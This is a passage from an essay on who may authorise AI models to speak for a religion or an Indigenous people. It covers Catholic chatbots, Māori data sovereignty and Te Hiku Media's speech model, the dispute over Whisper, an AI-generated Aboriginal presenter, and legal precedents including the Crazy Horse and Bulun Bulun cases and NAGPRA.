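He is right that refusing to build a Catholic tool doesn't stop people from asking. That supports a tool that describes Catholic teaching accurately and, to a lesser extent, one that applies it. It doesn't support "Father Justin", because a user can get a correct answer without a character dressed as a priest. The comparison with fallible priests is also weaker than it looks, because a priest who gives a bad explanation of the Trinity misleads only one parish, and his bishop can correct him.

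Marc Barnes, a Catholic writer who published *Delete Magisterium AI* in New Polity, would not accept even the modest version. In a later debate with Sanders, he argued that such chatbots are objectively evil because they generate probable statements about the faith, cannot take responsibility for them, and hold fake conversations, according to the summary in New Polity's *Debate*. If he is right, a pope could not fix the problem by approving the tool. The charge of fake conversation counts most against a simulated priest and least against a program that is presented as a librarian and links to its sources. The point about responsibility, which Alcoff also makes, is harder to answer. A model can't be ashamed of a bad answer or withdraw it, so a named person has to.

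Her doubt about separating description from advocacy also needs an answer, because the case for free description relies on that separation. She is right that an outsider's description can do damage, but requiring permission would be a bad remedy because a tradition's own critics would be the people most likely to be silenced. Peoples whose knowledge outsiders have taken have a further claim, based on their right to govern themselves.

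### Dissenters inside the tradition

Approval from the right office can settle who may speak for a tradition, but it can also cause problems. In Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, the columnist Phyllis Zagano, who sat on Pope Francis's first commission on women deacons and has long argued for ordaining them, writes that she asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches on ordaining women as deacons. She says it replied that "the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons" and cited two recent articles from a conservative academic journal.

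Zagano takes a side in this dispute, but the record supports her on the word "definitively". A later Vatican commission, whose conclusions came out in December 2025, opposed ordaining women as deacons but said its assessment did not allow a definitive judgment. Magisterium AI was roughly right about the likely outcome but wrong to treat the question as settled. The difference matters to Catholics because it determines whether they may keep arguing the question.

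No official had approved the answer. Approval would have made the error harder to remove, because a critic would have seemed to be disputing the Church rather than a piece of software. Human spokesmen in different dioceses contradict one another, which shows believers that a question is open. A single approved model gives thousands of people the same answer, in some 28 languages by Zagano's count. Leo XIV (2026), in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, warned that the few companies that control AI may be "even rewriting human history — including the history of the Church". A well-meaning Catholic product with a bishop's endorsement could rewrite that history more easily than a secular one, because Catholics would be less suspicious of it.

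Sanders plans to go further with Ephrem AI, due in 2027, which will answer moral and spiritual questions and offer prayers, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026). An office asked to endorse such a system should approve particular texts and uses for a limited time, and require the model to mark which teachings are binding and which are in dispute. Before deciding, it should hear from members of the tradition who expect the answers to go against them. Its approval should not give anyone the power to stop others from describing the tradition differently.

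Dissenters need a way to get an answer corrected, but they don't need a veto. If every faction had one, no tradition could build anything. When a woman asks whether she could ever become a deacon, an accurate reply would say that the Catholic Church does not ordain women as deacons, that its most recent commission on the subject advised against it, and that Rome has not made a final decision.

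## Who decides for an Indigenous people's voice, language and knowledge?

Mara's people have a council, and some of the stories on her tapes may belong to the people as a whole. If they do, her husband and children cannot settle that part of the company's request, because the council's claim rests on the people's right to govern itself and does not come through Mara. Indigenous data sovereignty is this right applied to data about Indigenous peoples and their lands, languages and knowledge, including recordings, songs and statistics.

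Like a church, an Indigenous people can object to a chatbot that misstates its teachings, but it also has a grievance over what outsiders have already taken. Governments took Indigenous peoples' land and punished their children for speaking their own languages, and collectors carried off objects and recordings. In New Zealand, the share of Māori who spoke the Māori language, te reo, fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to a report published by the Pulitzer Center. This history gives outsiders a stronger duty to ask permission before using an Indigenous people's voice, language or knowledge.

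### What privacy and copyright leave out

Copyright protects an author's work, and in most countries it ends 50 or 70 years after the author's death. A story that a people has told for centuries has no single author, and copyright in its first telling, if there ever was any, would have ended long ago. Copyright doesn't protect a language or a way of telling stories either. It does protect a recording, but the right often belongs to whoever made the recording. If a university researcher taped Mara in 1985, the university may own the copyright in the tape, though it has no other connection with the story.

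Privacy law protects individuals, usually living ones. A company could train a model on Mara's stories without revealing a private fact about anyone, so the council would have no grounds for complaint under that law. Shedlock, a Māori speaker in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, because many people hold the knowledge of a family, clan or tribe at any one time.

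New Zealand has considered filling this gap. In 1991 a group of Māori brought a claim, known as WAI 262, to the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears complaints that the government has broken its 1840 treaty with Māori. As Anyon‐Peters explains in a law article, the claim began with the commercial use of native plants and traditional knowledge, and the Tribunal's 2011 report extended to songs, dances, stories and art. The Tribunal proposed that anyone could object to an offensive or derogatory public use of such a work, but that only its guardians could prevent commercial use until the user had consulted them and, where appropriate, obtained their consent. More than a decade later, Parliament had not created the commission that was to run the scheme.

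Defenders of the public domain have good reason to worry about a right with no end date. Copyright expires so that later generations can use old works freely, and a permanent right over stories could silence critics, as would letting a religion control how others describe it. The Tribunal's scheme reduces this danger by limiting the veto to commercial use. A similar limit makes sense for AI models. A people can have a permanent say over who speaks in its name or sells its restricted knowledge without controlling everything written about it.

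### Declarations, principles and binding law

The best-known statement of the right is Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. It gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including their oral traditions, and the intellectual property over them. The Declaration is not a treaty and does not by itself bind states or companies. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four later endorsed it. In 2021 Canada passed a law requiring its federal government to bring Canadian laws into line with the Declaration, but that law puts no direct duty on a startup that wants to make an AI storyteller.

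The Declaration also relies on free, prior and informed consent, which means that a people decides collectively, before a project starts and with full information, whether it may go ahead. In Mara's case, the council would have to decide before the university handed over the tapes, because removing them from a trained model is difficult. The university could not threaten to cut a language programme if the council refused. The company would have to explain who would talk to the model, who would earn money from it, and what would happen when the underlying model changed.

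States disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in 2010, it said it understood the standard to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement. On that reading, a people has only standing. The reading is easier to defend for a road or a power line, because refusing one can leave other people without something they need. Nobody needs a chatbot that speaks as Mara's people, so it is hard to see what could justify overriding a refusal.

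In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles, which apply these ideas to data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles were a response to an earlier set, FAIR, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-catalogued recording of a ceremony on an open website could satisfy FAIR completely. Under CARE, it also matters whether the people agreed to put it there and whether they gain anything from it.

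First Nations in Canada developed OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s, when they were planning their own health survey. Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, can see it wherever it is, and ideally holds it physically. Physical possession matters for the tapes because the university controls the archive, even if Mara's council has an excellent claim to the recordings.

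Neither set of principles is law. They bind people who accept them, through a research contract, a funder's conditions or an institution's own rules. A company that finds Mara's stories online has not accepted them, so they do not bind it. Some institutions have begun to adopt such rules. According to the Arizona Department of Health Services' *ADHS and Tribal Nations Advance Indigenous Data Sovereignty Policy* (2026), the department adopted a policy on tribal health data that took effect on 1 April 2026 and treats the tribes as governments.

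### A tribal radio station's speech model

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of a people holding its own recordings. The station belongs to five tribes, and since the 1990s it has broadcast interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. Its article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) dates its move into digital work to a meeting on 30 May 2013, when elders and other native speakers confirmed that its purpose was to pass on the Māori of their region. The station put its archive on its own website in 2014. It later built a shared platform for Māori stations because, as NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* explains, the popular global platforms require users to sign over certain rights to what they upload.

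Transcribing the old interviews by hand took too long, so in 2018 Te Hiku's staff began teaching computers to do it. Volunteers in a community campaign recorded themselves reading Māori, producing nearly 400 hours of labelled speech, and Te Hiku trained its first speech-to-text model on those recordings. Its language experts then transcribed parts of the archive, a second expert checked each transcript, and the team trained a new model from scratch to handle both Māori and New Zealand English.

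Te Hiku calls itself the kaitiaki, or guardian, of the recordings and does not claim to own them. It publishes a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. Under the licence, Māori custom governs the use of the data and anything built from it, and any benefit goes back to the people the data came from. Mahelona (2022) adds, in the slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, that nobody may use the material for applications that surveil, discriminate or persecute. Te Hiku does not release its data openly and considers each request for access separately. It explains that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open-source technology, so giving the data away would mainly help others.

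Several companies have asked for the data without success. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori," said Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. In *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, he told Gazibara that those who had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service." Te Hiku does use large companies' software, including a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, but it keeps the recordings.

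According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, one New Zealand government lab outside the station has made the licence its default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, and embeds the terms in each image, report or video so that they are not lost. But a licence binds only those who accept it, so Te Hiku is protected mainly by its ability to refuse to hand over the files.

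The model works well on Te Hiku's own test recordings. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words actually spoken. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that this rate fell from 27% for the first model to 10%. Cleary (2024) gives a similar figure of 92% accuracy in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*. Te Hiku keeps the recordings private to protect the community's sovereignty, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Duncan and colleagues admit that the recordings favour the dialect of the far north, and that men's voices dominate the bilingual part.

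### The objection to Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system. Context reported that its training audio came from the web and that 1,381 of the 680,000 hours were in Māori. That is about 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. Members of Te Hiku's team objected in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they ask where the companies got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result openly. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

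A broadcaster that puts an interview online gives people access to it, as a university does when it lets them listen to Mara's tapes, but has not obviously permitted any other use. The speakers may have agreed to even less, perhaps only to talk to a radio host about their childhood.

Whisper's performance in Māori made matters worse. Its best model at the time had a word error rate of 38.5%, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the system. This can't be compared directly with Te Hiku's 10%, because OpenAI used a public test set called FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues found that the Māori part of FLEURS had only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly, and that the sentences they read, translated from Wikipedia, contained beginners' mistakes. As Te Hiku's model improved on elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS.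 Te Hiku takes this as evidence against FLEURS. It may also show that the model has specialised, but FLEURS is still a poor test of Māori because it rewards learners' errors.

OpenAI's defenders could say that nobody owns a language. Anyone may learn Māori, publish a dictionary or teach a class without asking permission, and a free transcription tool may help some learners. New Zealand's government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040. Kukutai (2024) notes that New Zealand law recognises the language as a treasure belonging to the Māori people, but this recognition does not create an office that licenses its use.

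This defence holds for the language but not for the recordings. A student who learns Māori from the radio doesn't copy 1,381 hours of other people's voices into a product. The objectors' best complaint is therefore about consent and who benefits, and it would remain even if Whisper's Māori were perfect. However, Whisper only writes down or translates what somebody has said. Presenting its own sentences as those of a Māori person would need a further permission.

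Telkom University's *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that needed less than eight hours of good recordings. The developers, Keegan and Eng, played real and synthetic clips to 68 fluent speakers, some of them relatives of the person who recorded the voice. The listeners told the clips apart 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The person recorded can agree to lend their voice, but it could then be used to read advertisements, prayers or a speech in a land dispute, and listeners might hear it as the voice of a people. That person's consent is necessary, but the community also has an interest in which uses are permitted.

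### Labels and tribal policies

Most Indigenous peoples do not hold their own archives, so they need a way to attach conditions to material that institutions keep. Local Contexts, a project that Jane Anderson and Kim Christen founded in 2010, offers Traditional Knowledge Labels. A community chooses a label, adapts the wording and attaches it to a catalogue entry. Some labels ask users to name the community or to avoid commercial use. Others explain that a recording is meant for a particular season, that only women or only men should hear it, or that it is secret. Institutions can't use the labels on a community's behalf, but they can post a separate notice that Indigenous interests may exist.

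The Passamaquoddy people of Maine have applied labels to wax-cylinder recordings that an anthropologist made of their ancestors in 1890. The Library of Congress now holds the recordings. They are too old for copyright to help the Passamaquoddy, but visitors to the library's website see the Passamaquoddy's terms next to the songs. Mara's council could ask the university to do the same with her tapes. The labels have no legal force and work only if somebody reads them. A program that collects files from the web for training can copy the files regardless of their labels.

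A government can do more within its own jurisdiction. Chuck Hoskin Jr., the Principal Chief of the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, signed the Nation's first AI policy on 21 August 2025. According to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy, vows to protect language, culture*, fluent speakers must back any AI application that involves the Cherokee language. A committee can approve, limit or prohibit AI tools. The policy permits ordinary uses such as summarising public information and writing code. The Nation's communications staff also spent a year using a secure, closed-source model to build a knowledge base and a "cultural branding voice", which help them draft tribal news. A people's own government can have an AI model write in its name, and this is less troubling because officials answer to voters for what they publish.

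*Cherokee Nation prepares for the future* (Hoskin, 2025) describes the policy as a framework for the Nation's employees and contractors. The policy does not bind an outside company that scrapes Cherokee text from the web. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Context that tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them.

Some tribal nations are still deciding how to govern AI. In November 2025, the University of Oklahoma's *AI in a Tribal Context* (2025) reported that no tribal nation was believed to have passed a law regulating AI. The following March, the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma's council voted 24–0 for a moratorium on generative AI and very large data centers on its lands, according to *Seminole Nation bans data center development on tribal lands* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026). A startup that wanted to build a data center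 had asked the Nation to sign a letter of intent and a non-disclosure agreement. Non-disclosure is hard to reconcile with informed consent, since members can't weigh a proposal that their leaders aren't allowed to describe to them.

### Who acts for the people?

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples says that Indigenous peoples may choose their representatives by their own procedures. Outsiders should respect that, but a company still has to find out what the procedures are, and several bodies may claim to represent the same people.

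An elected council is the easiest authority to find. It has an address, it can sign a contract, and community members can vote it out. But in some countries, colonial governments imposed these councils to replace older forms of authority. In Canada, elected councils of several Wet'suwet'en communities signed agreements for a gas pipeline across the people's territory, while hereditary chiefs, who hold authority over the land under Wet'suwet'en law, opposed it. Both sides had a serious claim to speak for the people, so a company that collects signatures only from the side that agrees has little evidence that the people consented.

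Councils also may not be the best judges of language or ceremony. The task force whose advice led to the Cherokee policy consisted of officials, including the attorney general and several heads of technology. *Report of the Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty, and Cybersecurity Task Force*, by Starr, Bunch and colleagues, nevertheless said that language technology should proceed under the guidance of people who speak Cherokee. This division of labour is sensible because speakers can recognize errors in the language, while the government has the power to refuse contracts.

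Elders are the natural authority for Te Hiku's work, but they and the five tribes can decide only for their own recordings. New Zealand has many other tribes, and Jones's remark that Māori should decide whether Siri speaks Māori doesn't specify which Māori. Whitihiko ki te Ao's *AI and te ao Māori* describes a gathering on AI where Māori disagreed, and the organisers said that none of the speakers was laying down rules. The Cherokee have a similar problem, because the Eastern Band in North Carolina and the United Keetoowah Band in Oklahoma share the language but have their own governments.

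A particular story or song may belong to a clan, and a few initiated people may be responsible for a ceremony. The council can't give permission on their behalf. The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five licences, modelled on Te Hiku's, that take account of the levels of Māori society. Australian courts have also considered an artist's duties to his clan, as in the Bulun Bulun case over a sacred design.

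Of the members of Te Hiku's five tribes, 84% live outside the far north. They are often the people who most need recordings and language tools, because they don't live near elders they could listen to, but they can easily miss a meeting in a village hall. The Navajo Nation has included members who live elsewhere in two ways. Its youth council has two seats for young people living off the reservation, according to Native News Online. When a bill to adopt an AI policy statement and set up a working group appeared in July 2026, the Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Naabik’íyáti’ Committee* (2026) invited comments by email as well as formal resolutions from local chapters.

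Consultation also has to include some teaching about AI. Anadisgoi reported that 74% of the Cherokee citizens in one study knew little or nothing about AI. Elders may be the most important people to ask and the least likely to have used a chatbot, so they should be able to try one before they answer.

These complications give the leaders' critics a real argument that a council's approval may not reflect what members want. They are a weaker reason to ignore a council's refusal, because a wrong refusal does less damage than a wrong approval, as with a single dead person, and the next council can reverse a refusal. A company should therefore need agreement from both the people's government and whoever holds the particular knowledge.

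Requiring two approvals will stop some good projects. That loss is acceptable if the rule covers only models that speak as the people or draw on restricted knowledge. The rule should not apply to a member who writes a memoir, criticises the council, or uses a chatbot to practise the language. Mara's daughter does not need the council's permission to say in her own name what her people taught her, except for anything she promised to keep secret.

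### The names of the dead and restricted knowledge

An AI model of a dead person can break a people's rules even when its output contains nothing false. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid the name, image and voice of someone who has died during a mourning period that may last months or years. In parts of central Australia, people use a substitute name such as Kumanjayi. Australian broadcasters commonly warn viewers that a programme may contain the images or voices of people who have died.

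A warning lets viewers turn off an old documentary, but a griefbot or replica would bring back a dead person's voice when relatives want it to be silent, and even a child with a phone could make one and send it to relatives. The custom of silence during mourning also affects when anybody can give consent. A family may be happy to hear the voice again once mourning ends, so a company that asks in the first month may be doing wrong merely by asking. The relatives with authority to end the restriction may not be those who would inherit under state law.

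Customs differ greatly between peoples, and a developer who applied the Australian rule everywhere would be wrong in New Zealand. Māori speakers often address the dead directly at formal gatherings. Te Hiku's article also addresses them, in a passage of acknowledgements that bids the dead farewell and says that the elders who contributed continue to guide Te Hiku's work. This does not mean that Māori would welcome an AI model that replied on behalf of the dead.

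Other rules restrict who may know something. In many Aboriginal communities, some ceremonies and stories belong to women and others to men, and some are only for people who have passed through particular stages of initiation. Australian law has occasionally protected such secrets. In 1976 Pitjantjatjara men obtained a court order stopping Northern Territory sales of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford, because it revealed knowledge that women and uninitiated men were not supposed to have. The claim succeeded because the men had shared this knowledge with Mountford in confidence. A similar claim would be much harder to make against a stranger who found the book in a library and trained a model on it.

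An archive can control who hears a tape, but a model trained on it can't do so reliably, because training mixes the restricted recording with everything else and the model answers anyone who uses it. A system that searches an archive and keeps the files separate can at least check who has logged in. If Mara recorded a women's story, it is safest to leave that tape out of training, even if the council, which may consist mostly of men, has approved the rest.

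People have already used AI to fake sacred images. In August 2025 several Facebook pages passed off an AI-generated picture as ancient rock art of Wandjina, a creation spirit of the Kimberley region of Western Australia. Experts said the picture did not match the region's traditional work (Dirga, 2025, *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'*). A more accurate picture would still have been a problem, because it would have imitated designs that particular families have the right and duty to paint.

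### A presenter who does not exist

"Bush Legend" is a series of short videos in which Jarren, an AI-generated Aboriginal man, introduces Australian animals to the sound of a didgeridoo, sometimes dressed in khaki and sometimes painted in ochre. According to Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*, some viewers commented that he deserved his own television show. Guenzler (2026) reported in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* that a South African man living in New Zealand ran the accounts, and that many of their nearly 200,000 followers seemed to think Jarren was real.

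None of the laws on replicas would help here, because Jarren copies no identifiable person whose heirs could sue or whose estate could license him. His maker also didn't need anyone's permission to share facts about crocodiles. According to the account's description, quoted in Net FM's *Jarren is hailed the 'Indigenous Steve Irwin'*, it uses AI visuals to share wildlife stories "for education and awareness". That purpose doesn't require a presenter who claims an identity.

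Jarren also belongs to no particular people. Australia has hundreds of Aboriginal peoples, with their own languages and rules about ochre and ceremony, so no council or elder could have approved a generic Aboriginal man. Many of Jarren's followers took his appearance as a reason to trust him, and a disclosure in the account's description does little to change that when the videos circulate without it. This weakens any defense his maker might make by comparing him to the Indigenous characters in novels, because readers know those characters are invented.

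Better labelling would remove the deception but leave a second objection. Reconciliation SA's *Beyond appropriation* argues that such accounts occupy space that could support Aboriginal people telling their own stories. Native writers made the same complaint to Anne Cameron, and it has more force against a persona that can post every day without a salary. The objection doesn't give any one person a veto over Jarren, but it is a good reason for platforms to reduce his reach and for a wildlife channel to hire an Aboriginal presenter.

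### Can consent freeze a culture?

Strict control over knowledge can contribute to its loss. Te Hiku's article acknowledges that people sometimes withhold knowledge from their own community for fear of exploitation, so it isn't passed on. It says that data should not sit like a relic in a museum. If every use of a story needs several approvals, young people may learn other stories instead.

Sam Woolagoodja, a Wororra lawman from the Kimberley, worked for decades with anthropologists, linguists and filmmakers, one of whom filmed him repainting Wandjina figures at Raft Point. The recordings and notes are now in institutions thousands of kilometres from his community, which makes them harder for his people to use. In the University of Western Australia's *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, his grandson Francis Woolagoodja and co-authors ask whether libraries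 are the best way to return knowledge that was never meant to be read from a page. A tool that let his descendants ask questions aloud and hear his own recorded answers could help them, and it would not need to invent anything in his voice.

A model can also fix a culture in one form. A storyteller changes the story for the listeners and the season, and her successors change it again. An AI model trained on one storyteller's tapes can make her version the standard one, especially if it is easier to reach than any living teacher. Te Hiku openly chose which form of Māori to favour. Its elders want to restore the sound of people who learned the language before English influenced it, so the test it cares about most uses four speakers born before 1930. When the model improved on their speech, it became slightly worse at understanding younger native speakers and bilingual conversation, and the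 team accepted this. Another community could reasonably have chosen the opposite, but an outside company would have had no right to make the choice.

Temporary permission is the sensible response to the danger of freezing. A council could approve a language tool for three years, hear complaints, and then renew or withdraw its approval. Each generation would get to decide again, which a permanent licence or ban would prevent.

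### Text that is already public

Much of the material is beyond anyone's control. Missionaries and anthropologists published Indigenous stories long before the web, and OpenAI released Whisper openly, so there are copies on computers that OpenAI cannot reach. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* working with Māori to clarify how others may use their data, then retraining and re-releasing Whisper without the Māori audio. The reply began by pointing out that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even if OpenAI had retrained every other version, existing copies of the old ones would still have worked.

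This is a good reason not to promise a people that it can get its words back, but it does not justify ignoring a refusal from now on. A developer can leave a labelled collection out of the next training run, even if the last one included it. A company can also tell its chatbot not to answer as a member of a named people, which does not require removing anything from the model.

A text may also be public because somebody published a story that its tellers had shared in confidence, or with no idea that anyone outside the room would hear it. Historians can still quote and discuss such a story, and a chatbot can report that an anthropologist recorded it in 1940 and that the community objects to its circulation. If Mara's stories are already in a library book, the council can't take back what the company has read, but it can still refuse to let the company's model tell them as "we".

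## Who prevails when family, community and public claim the same dead person?

Mara's husband wants the company to go ahead, but her people's council refuses because some of the stories on her tapes are restricted. Neither the law on publicity rights, which divides such decisions among heirs, nor principles such as CARE and OCAP, which concern peoples, covers both the husband and the council. Courts and legislators have settled similar conflicts over a famous name, a sacred design, bones and organs in different ways.

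### A name on a malt liquor

Crazy Horse, a Lakota leader who died in 1877, opposed his people's use of alcohol. In March 1992 Hornell Brewing, a New York company, began selling The Original Crazy Horse Malt Liquor. The US surgeon general and the Oglala Sioux tribe objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Brews Over Crazy Horse* (1993), and that autumn Congress banned the name from alcohol labels.

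Hornell sued, and in 1993 a federal judge struck down the ban as a violation of free speech. As Pommersheim explains in *The Crazy Horse malt liquor case*, the judge accepted that the government had a substantial interest in preventing alcohol abuse but found the link between the name and drinking "too remote and speculative". The ban was also too broad, because Congress had not limited it to areas where many Native Americans live. The name's offensiveness was not enough to justify the ban. The ruling protected Hornell's speech from the government but did not decide whether the name belonged to anyone.

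Crazy Horse's relatives then turned to the Rosebud Sioux Tribal Court in South Dakota, which appointed one of them, Seth Big Crow, administrator of the estate at his request. The estate sued Hornell and its bottler, Heileman, for defamation, emotional distress and violation of the right of publicity. It also claimed a traditional Lakota right to control the name. Crazy Horse died in 1877, so a right of publicity that lasted 70 years after death, as California's does, would have ended in 1947.

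The tribal trial court dismissed the case, the tribe's supreme court revived it, and the brewers asked the federal courts to stop it. In *Hornell Brewing Co. v. the Rosebud Sioux Tribal Court* (1998), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled for the brewers. It held that the tribal court had no authority over the dispute because the brewers made and sold the drink outside the reservation, and a tribe's "cultural interest" in conduct elsewhere was not enough. The tribal court had pointed out that members could see the advertising on the internet, but the federal judges rejected this argument, comparing the internet to national broadcasting. They did not decide whether the brewers had wronged anyone, and they left the estate free to sue in federal court.

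An AI company in another state could make the same argument about a chatbot that speaks as a Lakota leader. His tribe's council might be the best judge of what he would have said, but the tribe's court probably couldn't hear the case. The company's argument would be weaker if it had recorded elders on the reservation under a contract with the tribe, because tribal courts can have authority over outsiders who do business there.

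The estate sued again in federal court in 2000, joined by the Rosebud Sioux Tribe. SBC Holdings, the former Stroh's brewing company, which had taken over Heileman, settled in April 2001. Stawicki (2001), in *Crazy Horse Dispute Settled*, reported that its chairman, John Stroh III, travelled to the reservation to apologise in person. The company offered 32 blankets, 32 braids of sweet grass and 32 twists of tobacco, one of each for every state where it had distributed the drink, along with seven horses. It also transferred its claims to the name to the estate, agreed to destroy the packaging and promised never to use the name commercially, according to ICT, a Native news outlet. Hornell settled later, shortly before the trial was due to start. Because both companies settled, the suit did not test the Lakota right to the name in court.

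The relatives also disagreed about who the heirs were. Floyd Clown of the Cheyenne River reservation, who claims to be Crazy Horse's great-grandson, made a film of his family's account. A second family group called it lies, according to ICT's *New DVD release presents the contested story of Crazy Horse*. The two groups also dispute whether Crazy Horse was Minneconjou or Oglala, two divisions of the Lakota. Clown says in Wyoming Public Media's *Book Of Oral Histories Is First To Tell The Story* (2018) that a federal court appointed three administrators to determine the blood heirs, and that his family proved its line with probate, census, church and other records. In Chronicle Illinois' *‘Time to tell truth’*, he was still waiting for the administrators from Pine Ridge and Rosebud to prove theirs.

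This uncertainty would matter much more if SBC had bought the estate's permission to keep selling the drink, because permission from the wrong people would have been worthless. SBC's promise to stop is sound whoever the heirs turn out to be. An AI company that faces rival families can likewise honour a refusal from either one without first establishing who the heirs are, but it can't rely on permission from only one.

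### A painter who answers to his clan

Also in 1998, an Australian judge found a way to give a community some power over a right that belongs to one person. John Bulun Bulun, a senior member of the Ganalbingu people of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, painted *Magpie Geese and Water Lilies at the Waterhole* in 1978 with the permission of other senior members. The painting contains ritual knowledge about the waterhole where, in Ganalbingu belief, his ancestors emerged. R & T Textiles later imported about 7,600 metres of fabric that copied the painting and sold more than half of it.

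The company admitted infringing Bulun Bulun's copyright and accepted court orders against it. George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu, continued the case for the Ganalbingu people and asked the Federal Court of Australia to recognise that they also had an ownership interest in the copyright. Justice von Doussa refused because, under Australia's Copyright Act, the author owns the copyright and only people who create a work together can share it. He also found that Bulun Bulun did not hold the copyright on trust, because he had sold the painting and kept the money, and nobody suggested that this broke Ganalbingu custom.

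But the judge found that Bulun Bulun was a fiduciary, someone who must use a power in the interests of others. His people had let him use their ritual knowledge because they trusted him. He could sell his work but not exploit it in ways that broke Ganalbingu law, and he had to take reasonable action against anyone who copied it without permission. If he had refused to act, the clan could have gone to court itself. Since he had already sued and won, the judge dismissed the clan's claim.

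The fabric company took no part in the trial, so the only opposing legal arguments came from the government. The judge also did not need his remarks about what the clan could do in other circumstances to decide the case. They are still useful for Mara's tapes because they suggest that someone can own a right without being free to use it as they please. If her people taught Mara their stories on certain conditions, it would be odd if her husband could inherit her rights in them without those conditions. The judge did not decide whether such a duty passes to heirs.

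It also gives a community only indirect protection against strangers. The Ganalbingu could have stopped the fabric only by enforcing Bulun Bulun's copyright. If the university owns the copyright in Mara's tapes, Mara, who owed the duty to her people, never had the right they would need to enforce.

The court also heard that the consultation required depended on the use. Bulun Bulun could probably license the painting for an art book without asking the other traditional owners, but all of them would have to agree to mass production. Varying consultation by use would also suit AI better than a single rule. A chatbot that tells stories to thousands of visitors is much closer to the mass-produced fabric than to the art book.

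### Who comes first for bones

The Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act of 1990 requires federal agencies, and museums and universities that receive federal money, to return Native American human remains and certain objects to descendants or tribes that claim them. The current rules, in eCFR's *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Regulations* (2023), took effect in January 2024 and rank the claimants. For the remains of a known person, lineal descendants come first, followed by the tribe with the closest cultural affiliation, which means a connection through shared group identity. The order is the same for sacred objects, but objects of cultural patrimony, which are so central to a group that no individual could give them away, go only to the tribe.

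This order does not include husbands, because a lineal descendant must trace ancestry to the dead person. The rules let people trace it through traditional kinship systems as well as common-law descent. This could matter in a case like Crazy Horse's. ICT reports that he had no direct descendants, but a people whose kinship system counts a brother's grandchildren as one's own might still recognise lineal descendants.

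If several claims qualify, the institution tells the claimants about one another and then has 180 days to choose. If it can't, it must wait until the claimants agree or someone else decides, such as an arbitrator or a court. Claimants who agree to share count as one claimant.

The 2024 rules also require free, prior and informed consent before an institution exhibits remains or cultural items, gives anyone access to them or allows research on them. Chicago's Field Museum covered several displays in response, according to First American Art Magazine's *NAGPRA Update*. The rules require consent from "lineal descendants, Indian Tribes, or Native Hawaiian organizations" but don't specify whose answer prevails if a granddaughter agrees and her tribe refuses. The National NAGPRA Program's *Guidance on the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA)* (2024) refers to consent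 from "consulting parties", which could mean all of them but doesn't settle the question.

The public has a very limited claim under these rules. An institution can delay returning a cultural item that is indispensable to a scientific study of major benefit to the United States, but only if it shows that descendants or tribes consented to the study. A talking exhibit is very unlikely to be indispensable to such a study.

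The ranking also depends on which groups the government recognises. Officials removed all reference to Native groups without federal recognition from the final rules, according to the National Park Service. If Mara's people lacked that recognition, their council would have no place in the ranking, even if everyone in the region knew whose stories she told.

### Who comes first for organs

The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 1968, a model law for the states, ranks the relatives who may donate a dead person's organs (the text is reproduced in Queensborough Community College's *Uniform Anatomical Gift Act*). The spouse decides first, then adult children, parents and adult siblings. Relatives cannot donate if they know that the dead person would have objected, or that someone of the same or a higher rank objects. One child's objection therefore blocks a donation by another child but not by the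 surviving spouse.

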